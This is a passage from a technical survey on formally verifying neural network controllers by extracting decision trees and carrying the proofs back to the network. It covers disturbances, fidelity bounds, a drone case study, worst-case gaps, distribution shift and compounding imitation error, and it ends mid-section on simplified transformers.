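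Besides locating the unstable regions, we need to know how often the plant enters them. Suppose the plant x' = 1.2x + u is controlled by the three-leaf tree with borders at −0.5 and 0.5, and the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1. The unstable states lie between 0.4 and 0.6 from zero and make up only 4% of the interval from −5 to 5, but the closed loop keeps returning to them. Each correction leaves the state between 0.28 and 0.4 from zero, and this distance then grows until it passes 0.5. Unless the state is exactly zero, it eventually spends at least half of its steps in the unstable regions.

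*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) computes upper and lower bounds on the share of the input space in which small changes to the input leave an ensemble's decision the same. This avoids sampling, but it too counts a state the plant never visits as much as one it visits constantly. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) steers its search towards failures that resemble the training data. The failures it finds are more realistic, but the result again depends on the data. For a controller, the most relevant states to sample are those that occur when it runs the plant.

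### Adding sensor noise and model error to the proofs

High pointwise robustness at every visited state would not show that the closed loop works under disturbances. The unchanged action may still be wrong when the plant differs from its model, as the example at x = 4.2 in the first section illustrated. Low pointwise robustness can also be harmless. If a leaf outputs u = −0.7x, any measurement error changes the action, so the pointwise robustness is zero, but a slightly wrong push does little damage.

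To prove that the closed loop tolerates disturbances, an analyst has to include them in the equations:

x' = f(x, π(x + v)) + w

Here f is the model of the plant and π is the tree. The sensor error v can be any value in a set V. The term w, which covers outside forces and errors in the model, can be any value in a set W. Both v and w can change at every step. The tree receives x + v, but the plant moves from its true state x.

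A reachable-set computation then needs two changes. Before cutting the current set, the analyst widens each leaf's box by the largest sensor error, so that states near a border go to both leaves. After applying the dynamics, the analyst enlarges the result by W. An SMT solver can handle the same problem if the analyst adds v and w as unknowns at each step, constrained to their sets. Jain and colleagues' models also let a variable take any next value in a fixed interval, so an extra variable of this kind can represent a gust.

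For the three-leaf tree, the results are easy to check by hand. Each row of the table adds one disturbance to those above it.

| Disturbance | The tree brings back every state within | The state then stays within |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.6 |
| Sensor error of up to 0.1 | 5 | 0.72 |
| Gust of up to 0.1 per step | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| Growth factor anywhere from 1.15 to 1.25 | 3.6 | 0.85 |

The second row follows from the widened middle leaf. With a sensor error of 0.1, the tree may output zero for any state up to 0.6, and a state of 0.6 then grows to 0.72. Farther out, the error makes no difference because the tree still pushes at full strength in the right direction. The gust and the uncertain growth factor matter there because they reduce the distance from which a full push can bring the state back.

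A Lyapunov proof changes in a similar way. The function V can no longer fall all the way to zero, because a disturbance can always push the state away again. The analyst therefore chooses a small level c and proves two conditions for every permitted v and w:

- If V(x) > c, then V(x') < V(x).
- If V(x) ≤ c, then V(x') ≤ c.

The first condition needs to hold only within the region the proof covers, and trajectories must not leave that region. In continuous time, the condition becomes ∇V(x) · (f(x, π(x + v)) + w) < 0, where f now gives the state's rate of change.

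The leaf u = −0.7x applies when the measured state is between −1 and 1. If the sensor error v and the gust w are each at most 0.1 in magnitude, the closed loop is x' = 0.5x − 0.7v + w, so the next deviation is at most 0.5|x| + 0.17. This is smaller than |x| whenever |x| is above 0.34. With V(x) = x² and c = 0.34², both conditions hold for every state within 0.9 of zero, where the measured state cannot leave the leaf. The disturbances reduce asymptotic stability to practical stability, with a final deviation guaranteed to be at most 0.34.

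The set W can also account for the difference between a simplified model and the full equations, if the analyst can bound that difference over every state the proof covers.

These proofs hold only while the disturbances stay inside their sets, and real sensor noise often has no strict limit. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution and the analyst sets the limit at three standard deviations. A single reading exceeds the limit only 0.27% of the time, but over 200 independent readings the chance that at least one exceeds it is about 42%. A wider limit makes this less likely, but it enlarges the sets and makes the proof harder to complete.

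## Carrying a proof from the tree to the network

If the network will run the plant, a proof about the tree is useful only to the extent that the two controllers behave alike. We assume for now that the operating conditions are the same as during extraction, so the only new source of error is the difference between the tree and the network.

### Faults that only one controller has

In the toy Pong experiment, a solver found that the tree could miss a ball that started near the side of the screen. Bastani and colleagues note that the network did not have this fault but that they could not tell whether it had others. The counterexample was therefore no reason to distrust the network, and the later proof for the repaired tree does not show that the network never loses.

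A counterexample found in the tree is easy to check on the network by running it from the same starting state, but there is no such quick check for a proof. Jain and colleagues, for instance, proved that tree ensembles were safe, but the network those ensembles imitated drove into a wall.

Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, searched for hidden faults in controllers that swing up a pendulum or a cart-pole. They trained a deep network for each task and fitted simpler controllers, which were short formulas and networks with a single small layer, to its actions. Fitting alone gave poor results, so they also tuned the simpler controllers for reward. They then searched for the starting states with the worst outcomes. To prove that bad trajectories they found really exist, they used interval arithmetic,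 which keeps track of rounding errors.

On the pendulum, average returns in the training simulator were similar, at −149 for the deep network, −157 for the small network and −165 for the better of two fitted formulas. The worst 1,000-step trajectories differed far more, scoring −426 for the deep network, −927 for the small network and −9,870 for a formula. A pendulum that hangs motionless throughout scores −9,870, and both formulas output zero in that position. For one formula, Cyranka and colleagues also proved that the pendulum can repeat the same motion forever without settling upright.

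The deep networks had faults too. On the cart-pole, the deep network can provably keep the system oscillating slightly forever. None of the simpler controllers was a tree, so the comparison applies to extracted trees only by analogy. Still, it suggests that a surrogate can have serious faults of its own even when its average reward is close to the network's.

### What fidelity leaves out

Fidelity depends on which states are in the sample. The three-leaf tree and the two-unit network agree on 80% of states drawn evenly between −5 and 5, but they agree on only the first four states when the network runs for 200 steps from x = 3. After that, the state is within 1 of zero, where the network outputs −x and the tree outputs a constant. Fidelity on this run is 2%, although both controllers keep the state close to zero.

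Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning with Soft Decision Trees*, measured how often the trees agreed with the network on a grid of states. On the mountain car, trees that agreed with the network at about 80% of grid points already earned a similar reward. On the cart-pole, agreement predicted reward poorly for soft trees, whose tests give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Dahlin and colleagues suggest this is because the grid included many states the controllers seldom visit.

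An extracted model can also have high fidelity to a network but lose what made the network perform well. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted a linear model to a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The linear model explained 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variation in the actual costs. The network itself explained 87% of the variation in costs, and a linear model fitted directly to the costs explained 78%. This was a prediction task, so errors did not affect later states as a controller's errors do.

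### From disagreements to failures

Fidelity gives a bound on the network's failures if the sample consists of states the network visits. Let p(tree) and p(network) be the probabilities that the tree and the network fail within H steps. Suppose both start in the same state and are exposed to the same random events. As long as they choose the same actions, they pass through the same states. The network can therefore fail in a run where the tree succeeds only if the two choose different actions at some state along the way.

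If they disagree on a share ε of the states the network visits, the average number of disagreements per run is Hε. The probability of at least one disagreement cannot be larger than this average, so

p(network) ≤ p(tree) + Hε

The horizon is not squared here, as it was in the bound for behaviour cloning, since a run can fail only once.

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal state this bound for a team of drones. Their trees agreed with the networks in 97.9% of sampled states and an episode lasted up to 200 steps, so the added term is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. A probability is never more than 1, so the bound is vacuous, as they acknowledge. Over 200 steps, it would be vacuous for any agreement rate up to 99.5%.

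The analysis of the trees gave a collision probability of 0.3%, which is 0.7 percentage points below the 1% limit. Fidelity would have been sufficient if 200ε ≤ 0.007, which means ε ≤ 0.0035%, or at most one disagreement in about 28,600 states. Farooq and Iqbal measured fidelity on 20,000 states, so even a perfect score would not have established this. Showing it with 95% confidence would take about 86,000 independently sampled states without a disagreement.

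The requirement is stricter still for a team, because each drone has its own tree and a disagreement in any one drone can change the whole team's path. With five drones, the average disagreement rate per drone can be at most 0.0007%.

Replacing Hε with the share of runs that contain any disagreement tightens the bound when disagreements cluster in a few runs, as they often do. But measuring that share means running the network or the tree many times, and anyone who can simulate the network can count its failures directly, which gives a guarantee at least as good as the one derived from fidelity. For example, if 300 independent runs produce no failure, the failure probability is below 1% with 95% confidence.

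### The drone study

Farooq and Iqbal simulated the networks, so their study is a useful test of how well results for trees carry over in practice. The drones move on a 20 by 20 grid and try to capture three stationary targets within 200 steps. At each step, a drone can stay or move in one of four directions. It can also send one of 128 messages to drones within a distance of 8.

Trees trained on the 14 numbers that each drone observes agreed with the networks only 78.2% of the time. Farooq and Iqbal therefore designed 50 features. Features for positions and distances raised agreement to 89.4%, those for messages to 94.7%, and those for task progress to 97.9%. Increasing the depth of the trees from 15 to 20 more than doubled their size but raised agreement by only 0.4 percentage points.

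The researchers translated the trees into a Markov chain, a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The model checker PRISM can compute how likely such a system is to reach a particular outcome, such as a collision. The model must be able to calculate from its own state every feature that the trees test. This is simple for positions and messages, but a feature such as recent reward required extra variables to record the last few steps.

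The model has two sources of chance: the drones' starting positions and the tree's errors. The error rate at each leaf is based on how often the network chose that leaf's action in a separate sample of states. If it did so 94% of the time, which was the average over leaves, the modelled drone takes that action with probability 0.94 and otherwise picks another at random. But the network's real disagreements with the tree may not be random. If the network makes the same unexpected choice whenever a particular situation recurs, the model would underestimate the danger of that situation.

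Five drones have too many possible states to analyse jointly, so Farooq and Iqbal analysed each of the ten pairs separately and added the ten collision probabilities. The sum is a valid upper limit if the probability for each pair is correct. But the drones in a pair also react to the other drones, which the model replaces with random processes estimated from another 1,000 episodes. For three drones, which could be analysed jointly, adding the pairs gave 0.12% and the joint analysis gave 0.10%.

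The analysis for five drones took 52 minutes. Of the 18 properties, 16 met their thresholds, including all five safety properties. The probability of capturing all three targets was 43.8%, below the required 50%, and the probability that the drones divided up their roles was 68.8%, below the required 75%.

Farooq and Iqbal then ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and reported six of the properties.

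| Property | Tree model | Networks in simulation | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.09 |
| Leaving the grid | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.26 |
| Safe distance always kept | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.29 |
| At least one target captured | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.25 |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 0.68 |
| All three targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% | 0.98 |

The paper describes the safety differences as within the 95% confidence intervals, but every difference in the table is larger than its margin of error. The model and the networks therefore behave differently, though only slightly on safety. The networks did better on all six properties, but the method does not guarantee this.

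They attribute the close match on safety to where the disagreements occurred. About 68% were in crowded areas, with at least three other drones in communication range, and only 7% were in states where another drone was within a distance of 2. That 7% is reassuring if the drones spend much more than 7% of their time that close together, but worrying if they spend much less.

The paper's estimate of the worst possible error contains a slip. Farooq and Iqbal allow an error of up to 0.08 percentage points for each pair of drones. Seven drones form 21 pairs, so they get a total of 1.68 points, which they conclude is well below the 1% limit when it is above it. Even with five drones, the errors for ten pairs plus the computed 0.3% come to 1.1%. The 0.08 figure is also just the change in the overall collision probability when they halved the data used to model the other drones, not a proven maximum.

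Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that their results are conservative. They suggest replacing the estimated probabilities with intervals, which they expect would raise the collision figure to about 0.8%. The study's best evidence that the networks seldom cause collisions comes from simulating the networks themselves.

### Treating the gap as a disturbance

A proof about the tree can cover the network without relying on sampled states if the analyst knows δ, the largest difference between the two controllers' actions over a given set of states. Within that set, the network's closed loop is the tree's closed loop with a disturbance of at most δ added to the action. Any proof about the tree that allows for such a disturbance therefore also holds for the network, as long as the state stays in the set.

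Consider the tree whose middle leaf outputs u = −0.7x between −1 and 1. In that leaf, the network's closed loop is

x' = 0.5x + e, with |e| ≤ δ

After n steps from x₀, the state is at most 0.5ⁿ|x₀| + 2δ from zero. The first term shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the state eventually comes within 2δ of zero or arbitrarily close to that range. If δ is at most 0.5, the state never leaves the leaf.

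The two-unit network outputs −x in this range, so its gap to the tree is 0.3|x| and δ is 0.3. The proof then allows a final deviation of 0.6, although the network brings the state to zero. Using the same δ for the whole leaf loses some precision. With the error bounded by 0.3|x| instead, the next deviation is at most 0.5|x| + 0.3|x| = 0.8|x|, which proves convergence to zero. Asymptotic stability therefore carries over only if the gap shrinks as the state approaches the target.

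For the three-leaf tree with constant actions, the gap to the same network is 0.5. A proof that allows for a disturbance of that size shows only that states within 2.5 of zero return to within 1.1 of zero and stay there, although the network brings back every state within 5 of zero.

Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, applied the same argument to an electrical power converter. Their proven controller was slow because it solves an optimisation problem at every step, and the network was a faster imitation of it. They designed the slow controller to tolerate disturbances of up to 0.1 in the action. The actions of a network with two layers of 50 units differed from the slow controller's by at most 0.073, so the network keeps the converter within its limits and brings it into a small set around the target. Switching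 to a linear controller inside that set makes the converter converge to the target itself.

Without such a switch, full convergence is harder to prove. Schwan and colleagues examined an earlier method that requires the gap to change only slowly with the state near the target. On a simple test plant, the method allowed a rate of change of at most 0.044, but the rates for their trained networks were generally orders of magnitude higher.

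The surrogate does not have to be a tree or another controller. *Cocktail* (2021) encloses a network between polynomials with a known error and adds that error to the external disturbances. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) combines certified bounds on a network's output with robust control theory to find a set that the closed loop never leaves.

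If the tree is robust to measurement errors, the worst-case gap δ also limits how much those errors can change the network's action. The network's and the tree's actions differ by at most δ at any state, so between two states x and y the network's action changes by at most 2δ more than the tree's. At x = 2, a measurement error of less than 1.5 leaves the three-leaf tree's action unchanged, so the two-unit network's action can change by at most 1. The actual change is less than 0.5.

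### Computing the worst-case gap

Testing the controllers at many states gives only a lower bound on δ, since the largest difference may occur at an untested state. To find an upper bound, an analyst can examine the tree's leaves one at a time. Within each leaf, the tree's action is a constant or a linear formula, so the analyst must find the state in the leaf's box where the network's action differs most from the tree's.

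A mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, can find this state exactly for a ReLU network. Suppose a unit receives the weighted sum y, which lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, and outputs z. Adding a variable β that must be 0 or 1, the unit becomes four linear constraints:

z ≥ 0
z ≥ y
z ≤ y − L(1 − β)
z ≤ Uβ

If β is 1, the second and third constraints force z to equal y, so the unit is on. If β is 0, the first and fourth force z to be 0, so the unit is off. The solver searches over the combinations of on and off units for the largest gap, and skips groups that cannot produce a larger gap than the largest found so far.

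Looking at one leaf at a time helps because many units are always on or always off within its box. In the right-hand leaf of the three-leaf tree, the unit max(0, x + 1) is always on for x between 0.5 and 5, so only max(0, x − 1) needs a β. When this second unit is off, the network outputs −x, which differs from the tree's action of −1 by at most 0.5. When it is on, the network outputs −1 and the gap is zero.

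Bound propagation is faster but less exact. It computes the range of each unit, layer by layer, from the ranges of the state variables. In the same leaf, x + 1 lies between 1.5 and 6, and max(0, x − 1) lies between 0 and 4. Combining the extremes gives a range of −5 to 3.5 for the network's action and a gap of up to 4.5. This bound on the gap is valid but nine times the true maximum, because it combines extremes that cannot occur at the same x.

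More precise methods keep each unit's output as a linear expression in x rather than just a range. Above x = 1, the network's action is 1 − (x + 1) + (x − 1), which simplifies to −1. Cutting the leaf at x = 1 then gives the exact gap of 0.5. Schwan and colleagues explain that good bounds also help the mixed-integer solver by letting it discard more combinations early.

Either method requires analysing the network, which the tree was meant to avoid. But each calculation concerns a single decision and does not involve the dynamics, so errors do not build up from step to step. The number of calculations grows with the number of leaves, which is another reason to prefer a small tree.

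### Estimating the gap from samples

When the network is too large for these methods, sampling can still give a statistical bound on the gap. In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) studied networks that control a pendulum, a mountain car and a cart-pole from camera images. They trained small networks to imitate them using the true state as input, computed the small networks' reachable sets, and widened those sets to allow for the difference between the two kinds of network.

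To decide how much to widen them, they divided the starting states into regions and ran both controllers from 60 random starts in each. They recorded the largest distance between the two trajectories in each pair of runs and took the third-largest of the 60 values. Conformal prediction, a simple argument about ranks, shows that for a new random start, the distance stays below this value with a probability of at least 95%, however the distances are distributed.

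This guarantee applies to one start drawn at random. In their theorem, Geng and colleagues claim a 95% probability that the widened set contains the trajectories from all starts, which does not follow. If 3% of starts led to a much larger difference, the widened set could exclude their trajectories even though the guarantee for a random start was true. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that relying on random samples weakens the exhaustive guarantee of formal verification.

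They also tried widening the range of actions at each step instead of widening the final sets. They used simulation to judge which cells were truly safe, and the table shows the share of those cells that each version could verify.

| Task | Gap between trajectories | Gap between actions |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 79% | 41% |
| Mountain car | 72% | 27% |
| Cart-pole | 75% | 72% |

For both versions, at least 97.9% of the cells declared safe were safe in simulation. The version that compares actions verified fewer cells, which is unsurprising because a wider range of actions enlarges the reachable set again at every step. But a limit on the distance between trajectories applies only to the starting states and horizon of the test runs.

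### Controllers with a few separate actions

A single δ is of little use when the controller chooses among a few separate actions, as in the cart-pole. The tree and the network will hardly ever switch from a left push to a right push at exactly the same border. Between their two borders, one pushes left and the other pushes right, so the gap between their outputs is as large as it can be, even when the region between the borders is very thin.

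Suppose a network that outputs only −1, 0 or 1 controls the one-dimensional plant. A solver has proved that the network agrees with the three-leaf tree except where |x| is between 0.4 and 0.6. In these two bands, the network may output either 0 or the push towards zero. The worst-case gap between the network and the tree is 1, and a disturbance of 1 at every state could cancel the tree's strongest push, so the proof would fail for every starting state.

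The analyst can instead allow both actions in the two bands and only the tree's action elsewhere. This gives the same result as the sensor error of up to 0.1 in the previous section, which could also lead to either action within 0.1 of a border. Every state within 5 of zero still returns and then stays within 0.72.

The analyst again goes through the tree one leaf at a time to find where the controllers agree. Such a network usually computes a score for each action and picks the action with the highest score. For a leaf with action a, a solver searches the leaf's box for a state where some other action scores at least as high as a. If there is none, the network agrees with the tree throughout the leaf. Otherwise the analyst cuts the box into smaller ones and repeats the search. In any box still unresolved when time runs out, the proof must allow every action the solver has not ruled out.

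*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) applies the same principle without a tree. It divides the states into cells, uses a network verifier to find the network's possible actions in each cell, and assumes that the network can take any of them from any point in the cell.

Allowing extra actions makes the reachable set larger and splits it into more pieces. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) notes that networks with discrete actions already tend to amplify approximation errors in reachability analysis. It converts the network into an exactly equivalent tree, which removes the gap between the two. With an approximate tree, the result depends heavily on where the unresolved boxes lie. In the one-dimensional example, the closed loop keeps returning to these boxes, so even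 thin ones affect the result.

If the proof fails, the solver may produce a trajectory that ends in failure. The analyst can then compare the network's action with the tree's at each state along it. If they all match, the network has a real fault, at least in the model of the plant. If they differ at some state, the trajectory is spurious, and the analyst can divide the box around that state more finely and try again. Bastani and colleagues could have used this procedure on toy Pong, where the tree has only 16 leaves, to find out whether the network ever loses.

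## When the system meets states unlike the training data

Suppose a network controls the plant x' = 1.2x + u by outputting −0.7x, capped at 0.7 in either direction. This is the two-unit network from the first section with its output multiplied by 0.7. Suppose also that the motor can now deliver any push, so only the network limits the action. An engineer records the network's actions at states between −1 and 1, where the cap has no effect, and fits a tree with linear leaves. The tree has a single leaf, u = −0.7x. Its fidelity is perfect and would remain so on any number of further samples from the same interval.

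With this tree, the closed loop is x' = 0.5x, and the Lyapunov function V(x) = x² proves that the state converges to zero from every start. The network cannot recover from any start beyond 3.5, because beyond 1 it applies a force of only 0.7, while the deviation grows by a fifth per step before this force is applied. From x = 4, the tree takes the state to 2, 1 and 0.5, but the network takes it to 4.1, 4.22 and 4.36.

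The proof is correct for the tree, but its conclusion is false for the network. DAgger would not have exposed the problem, because both controllers keep every state that starts between −1 and 1 inside that interval. A three-leaf tree that reproduces the cap fits the data equally well. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (Saves, Palar and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar difficulty, called the Rashomon effect, with models that imitate computationally demanding simulations. Several models can be equally accurate while relying on different internal logic.

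Computing the worst-case gap would have exposed the problem, because it uses the network's weights rather than samples. Between −R and R, for R above 1, the largest gap between the two controllers is 0.7(R − 1). Treating this gap as a disturbance proves that the network keeps the state in the interval if 0.5R + 0.7(R − 1) ≤ R, which holds only up to R = 3.5. The analyst still has to choose an interval wider than the training data.

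### What a shift can undermine

The proof about the tree applies to a specific set of equations and states, so it remains valid when operating conditions change. But the other three conditions from the first section may no longer hold. The tree may no longer match the network, the model may no longer match the plant, and the system may start in states or meet disturbances that the proof did not cover.

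If the tree itself runs the plant, it no longer matters whether the tree matches the network, and the start at x = 4 is harmless. The other two failures can still occur. Suppose the real motor can deliver a push of at most 1, and the model left this out. At x = 5.1 the tree outputs a push of 3.57, the motor delivers 1, and the state moves to 5.12 and keeps growing. The plant may also start outside the set that the proof covers. Schilling and colleagues' proof for the cart-pole assumes that the pole starts almost upright, so it does not cover a pole knocked ten degrees to one side.

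### Where shifts come from

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides the interaction between a controller and its environment into five parts that can change: the starting states, the sensor readings, how the system executes the chosen action, how the plant responds, and the reward. A controller that has finished learning no longer uses the reward, which leaves four. The table shows one change of each kind for the capped network and its tree.

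| Change | Capped network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| The state starts at 4 | Diverges | Converges to 0 |
| The sensor reads 0.5 too high | Settles at −0.7 from starts within 3.5 | Settles at −0.7 |
| The motor delivers a quarter of each push | Diverges from every start except 0 | Diverges from every start except 0 |
| The growth factor is 1.25 | Recovers only from starts within 2.8 | Converges to 0 |

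The tree works under two of these changes and fails under the other two. Wibowo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared learning methods in published benchmarks and in small grid worlds of their own. The methods ranked differently depending on which part had changed, and no method did best under every change. They conclude that good performance under one shift is not evidence of robustness to another. None of the earlier studies they mapped had tested changes in the sensors or in how actions were executed.

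Changes to other controllers can also shift the states a controller meets. In the drone study, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, each drone reacts to its neighbours, so retraining one drone changes the conditions for the rest. Retraining would also invalidate the verification's model of the neighbours, which was based on episodes run with the existing networks.

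The distribution of states can shift even when nothing outside the controller changes, because each controller creates its own. This is why the three-leaf tree matched the original two-unit network on most states drawn evenly but on very few of those in the network's own run. Wibowo and colleagues would not count this as a shift in the environment, because every part of the environment still works as before, but it has the same effect on a claim about fidelity.

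The same feedback can invalidate a model of the plant. *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Benard convection* (2026) describes controllers trained to calm the circulation in a heated fluid, using a learned model in place of the full simulation. The fluid starts with four circulating cells, and the controllers learned to merge them into two. Data from random actions contained hardly any two-cell states, so a model trained on that data could not predict them, and the controller stopped improving. A second model, trained alongside its controller, predicted the two-cell states better but the initial four-cell state less accurately.

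### How much disagreement a shift can add

Let D be the set of states where the tree and the network choose different actions. Write P(D) for the probability of D under the old state distribution and Q(D) for its probability under the new one. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of states. Since D is one such set,

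Q(D) ≤ P(D) + TV(P, Q)

In the drone study, the trees disagreed with the networks on 2.1% of sampled states. If the new distribution is at a distance of 0.1 from the old one, the disagreement may reach 12.1%, which happens if the tree and network disagree on all the states that become more common.

A different bound applies if no state becomes more than M times as common as before:

Q(D) ≤ M · P(D)

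This bound is often tighter when the shift only changes the mix of familiar situations. About 68% of the drones' disagreements occurred in crowded areas. Suppose the drones spend a quarter of their time in such areas, a share that Farooq and Iqbal do not report. The disagreement rate would then be 5.7% in crowded areas and 0.9% elsewhere. If the drones start in a cluster and spend three quarters of their time in crowded areas, the overall rate would rise to 4.5%, provided the rate within each type of area stays the same. M is 3, so the second bound gives 6.3%. The total variation distance is 0.5, so the first bound gives 52.1%.

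Neither bound is of any use for states that the old distribution never produced. Such states make M infinite, and if all the new states are of this type, the total variation distance is 1. In the opening example, moving the starting states from the interval between −1 and 1 to the one between 3 and 5 raises the disagreement there from zero to 100%. If a share α of the new states never occurred before, and no other state becomes more than M times as common, the two arguments combine to give

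Q(D) ≤ α + M · P(D)

This is informative only if the share α is very small. Engineers also rarely know α, M or the total variation distance before deployment, and estimating them from samples is hard when the state has many variables.

All these bounds count disagreements regardless of their consequences. If the starting states are spread evenly from −1.25 to 1.25, the capped network and its tree disagree on 20% of them, but both controllers bring every starting state back to zero. If 99% of the starting states lie between −1 and 1 and the other 1% are at x = 4, the two disagree on only 1% of them, but the network fails on all of that 1%.

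### How small errors compound

The total variation bound also shows how errors build up when the tree and the network run separately. Suppose both start in the same state and face the same random events, and at every step the tree disagrees with the network on a share ε of the states the network reaches. Their paths are identical until the first disagreement, so the probability that they have split before step t is at most tε, and so is the total variation distance between their state distributions at that step. By the bound above, the tree then disagrees with the network on at most a share ε + tε of the states the tree reaches at step t.

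With ε = 2.1%, this limit is 23.1% at step 10 and passes 100% at step 47. Summed over T steps, the limit is about T²ε/2 disagreements, which grows quadratically with T, as the bound for behaviour cloning does.

This argument applies only when the imitator's action can exactly match the expert's. When actions are continuous, the imitator's output almost never exactly equals the expert's, so ε is close to 1 and the bound is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which n samples are enough to learn a function to within about 1/n, although the estimate is exactly right almost nowhere. A bound for continuous actions has to use the size of the errors instead of their number, and small errors can grow exponentially.

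A variant of their one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the plant is x' = ax + u, where a is either 1.2 or −1.2 and the person training the imitator does not know which. The expert outputs u = −ax, which brings the state to zero in one step and keeps it there. If every recording begins after that step, the data contain only x = 0 and u = 0, which fit either sign of a. Now suppose a small mistake moves the state to x = 0.001. Close to zero, a smooth imitator that outputs zero at zero behaves like u = kx for some number k, so each step multiplies the state by 1.2 + k or by −1.2 + k. Whatever k is, at least one of these factors is 1.2 or more in absolute value, so for at least one of the two plants the deviation grows from 0.001 to about 1.5 within 40 steps.

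This plant is unstable without control, but Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error can also grow exponentially on stable plants. They construct two plants, each with an expert that keeps it stable. The recorded data look the same for both, but each expert would destabilise the other's plant. Doing nothing would be safe on both plants but would not fit the data. For smooth imitators that choose each action from the current state alone, the error in operation can be at least proportional to 1.05ᴴ times the best achievable error on the recorded data, where H is the number of steps. The error grows this way up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the imitator is. Over 200 steps, 1.05ᴴ is about 17,000.

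That theorem does not cover trees in general, because a tree's action can jump at the border between two of its regions. But a linear leaf around the target is smooth inside its region, so small errors could grow there in the same way.

A second theorem covers every imitator, including trees, when the plant is unstable without control. On some plants of this type, the error grows in proportion to 2ᴴ until it reaches a constant, where H is the horizon in steps. The theorem requires H to be at most e^(d/8)/2, where d is the number of state variables. A horizon of 200 steps therefore requires at least 48 variables, and the theorem does not apply to the four-variable cart-pole at any horizon.

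In one dimension, an imitator whose output jumps can avoid the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues divide the states around zero into rings, each 5.76 times as large as the next one inwards when the growth factor is 1.2. The controller outputs 1.2x in every second ring and −1.2x in the others. For either sign of a, one formula sends the state to zero in one step, and the other enlarges it until it enters a ring with the right formula. The state therefore reaches zero in at most three steps. A tree with linear leaves could contain many such rings, but nothing would lead a program that copies a network's actions to build them.

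When the controller chooses among a few separate actions, as on the cart-pole, the extra cost grows at most polynomially with the horizon. Exponential growth is mainly a risk for trees that imitate continuous actions.

### What a stability proof and noisy data can prevent

The negative results assume that whoever trains the imitator does not know the plant's dynamics. An engineer with a correct model can reject any imitator that fails to stabilise it, for example by requiring a stability proof for the tree. Simchowitz and colleagues give two conditions under which the expected total costs of imitator and expert differ by at most a constant multiple of the imitator's total error on the expert's states, where the constant does not depend on the horizon. The effect of any disturbance on the imitator's closed loop must die out exponentially, and the imitator's action must not jump.

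The tree u = −0.7x meets both conditions. If a network's actions along its own path stay within δ of −0.7x, that path stays within 2δ of the tree's path from the same start. But δ has to hold for the states that the network meets in operation. For the capped network, δ is zero when the state starts between −1 and 1, but that value can't be used to predict what happens from x = 4. A stability proof can therefore show that small errors won't compound, but not what the network does in states that nobody examined.

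More varied data can also prevent some of the compounding of errors. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth when the expert's states are spread widely enough and both expert and imitator are smooth. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) obtain this spread by adding random noise to the expert's actions while it runs the plant, so the data include the expert's responses to small deviations. In their tests on the half-cheetah, enough noise worked about as well as methods that query the expert over several rounds, such as DAgger.

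They also analyse action chunking, in which the imitator carries out a short sequence of actions without observing the state in between. This avoids exponential growth if the plant is stable without control. It would not help on x' = 1.2x + u, where any deviation grows until the controller next observes the state.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* uses noise in the same way to extract a decision tree that balances a pole. The noise drives the pole close to falling, so the data include recoveries that would never occur in an undisturbed run.

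How much the noise reveals depends on its size. In the opening example, noise of up to 0.4 in the action keeps every state between −1 and 1, and the extracted tree does not change. With noise of up to 0.6, the state sometimes passes 1, and the recorded actions begin to show the cap. An engineer who did not know about the cap could not tell which amount was enough.

### Simplified models outside their training data

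Experiments on language models show that a simplified model can closely match the original on familiar data but differ from it on unfamiliar data. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) simplified parts of small transformers and compared the results with the originals on both kinds of input. A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of symbols, in this case to predict the next one. Its attention heads determine which earlier symbols each prediction draws on. Each head computes a list of numbers called a query at the current position and compares it with a similar list, called a key, at each earlier position.

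The researchers tried three simplifications. The first reduced the queries and keys to a few dimensions, chosen to preserve most of their variation across 1,000 training sequences. The second grouped the queries and keys from those sequences into clusters and replaced each with the centre of the nearest cluster. The third, one-hot attention, made the head use only the best-matching position and did not depend on data.

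The main task was to close brackets correctly. The training data were 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The test measured how accurately the network predicted closing brackets that came at least ten positions after their opening brackets. One test set of 20,000 sequences reused bracket patterns from the training data but changed the bracket types, two others had new patterns, and a fourth had deeper nesting. The original network was almost perfect on new patterns and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

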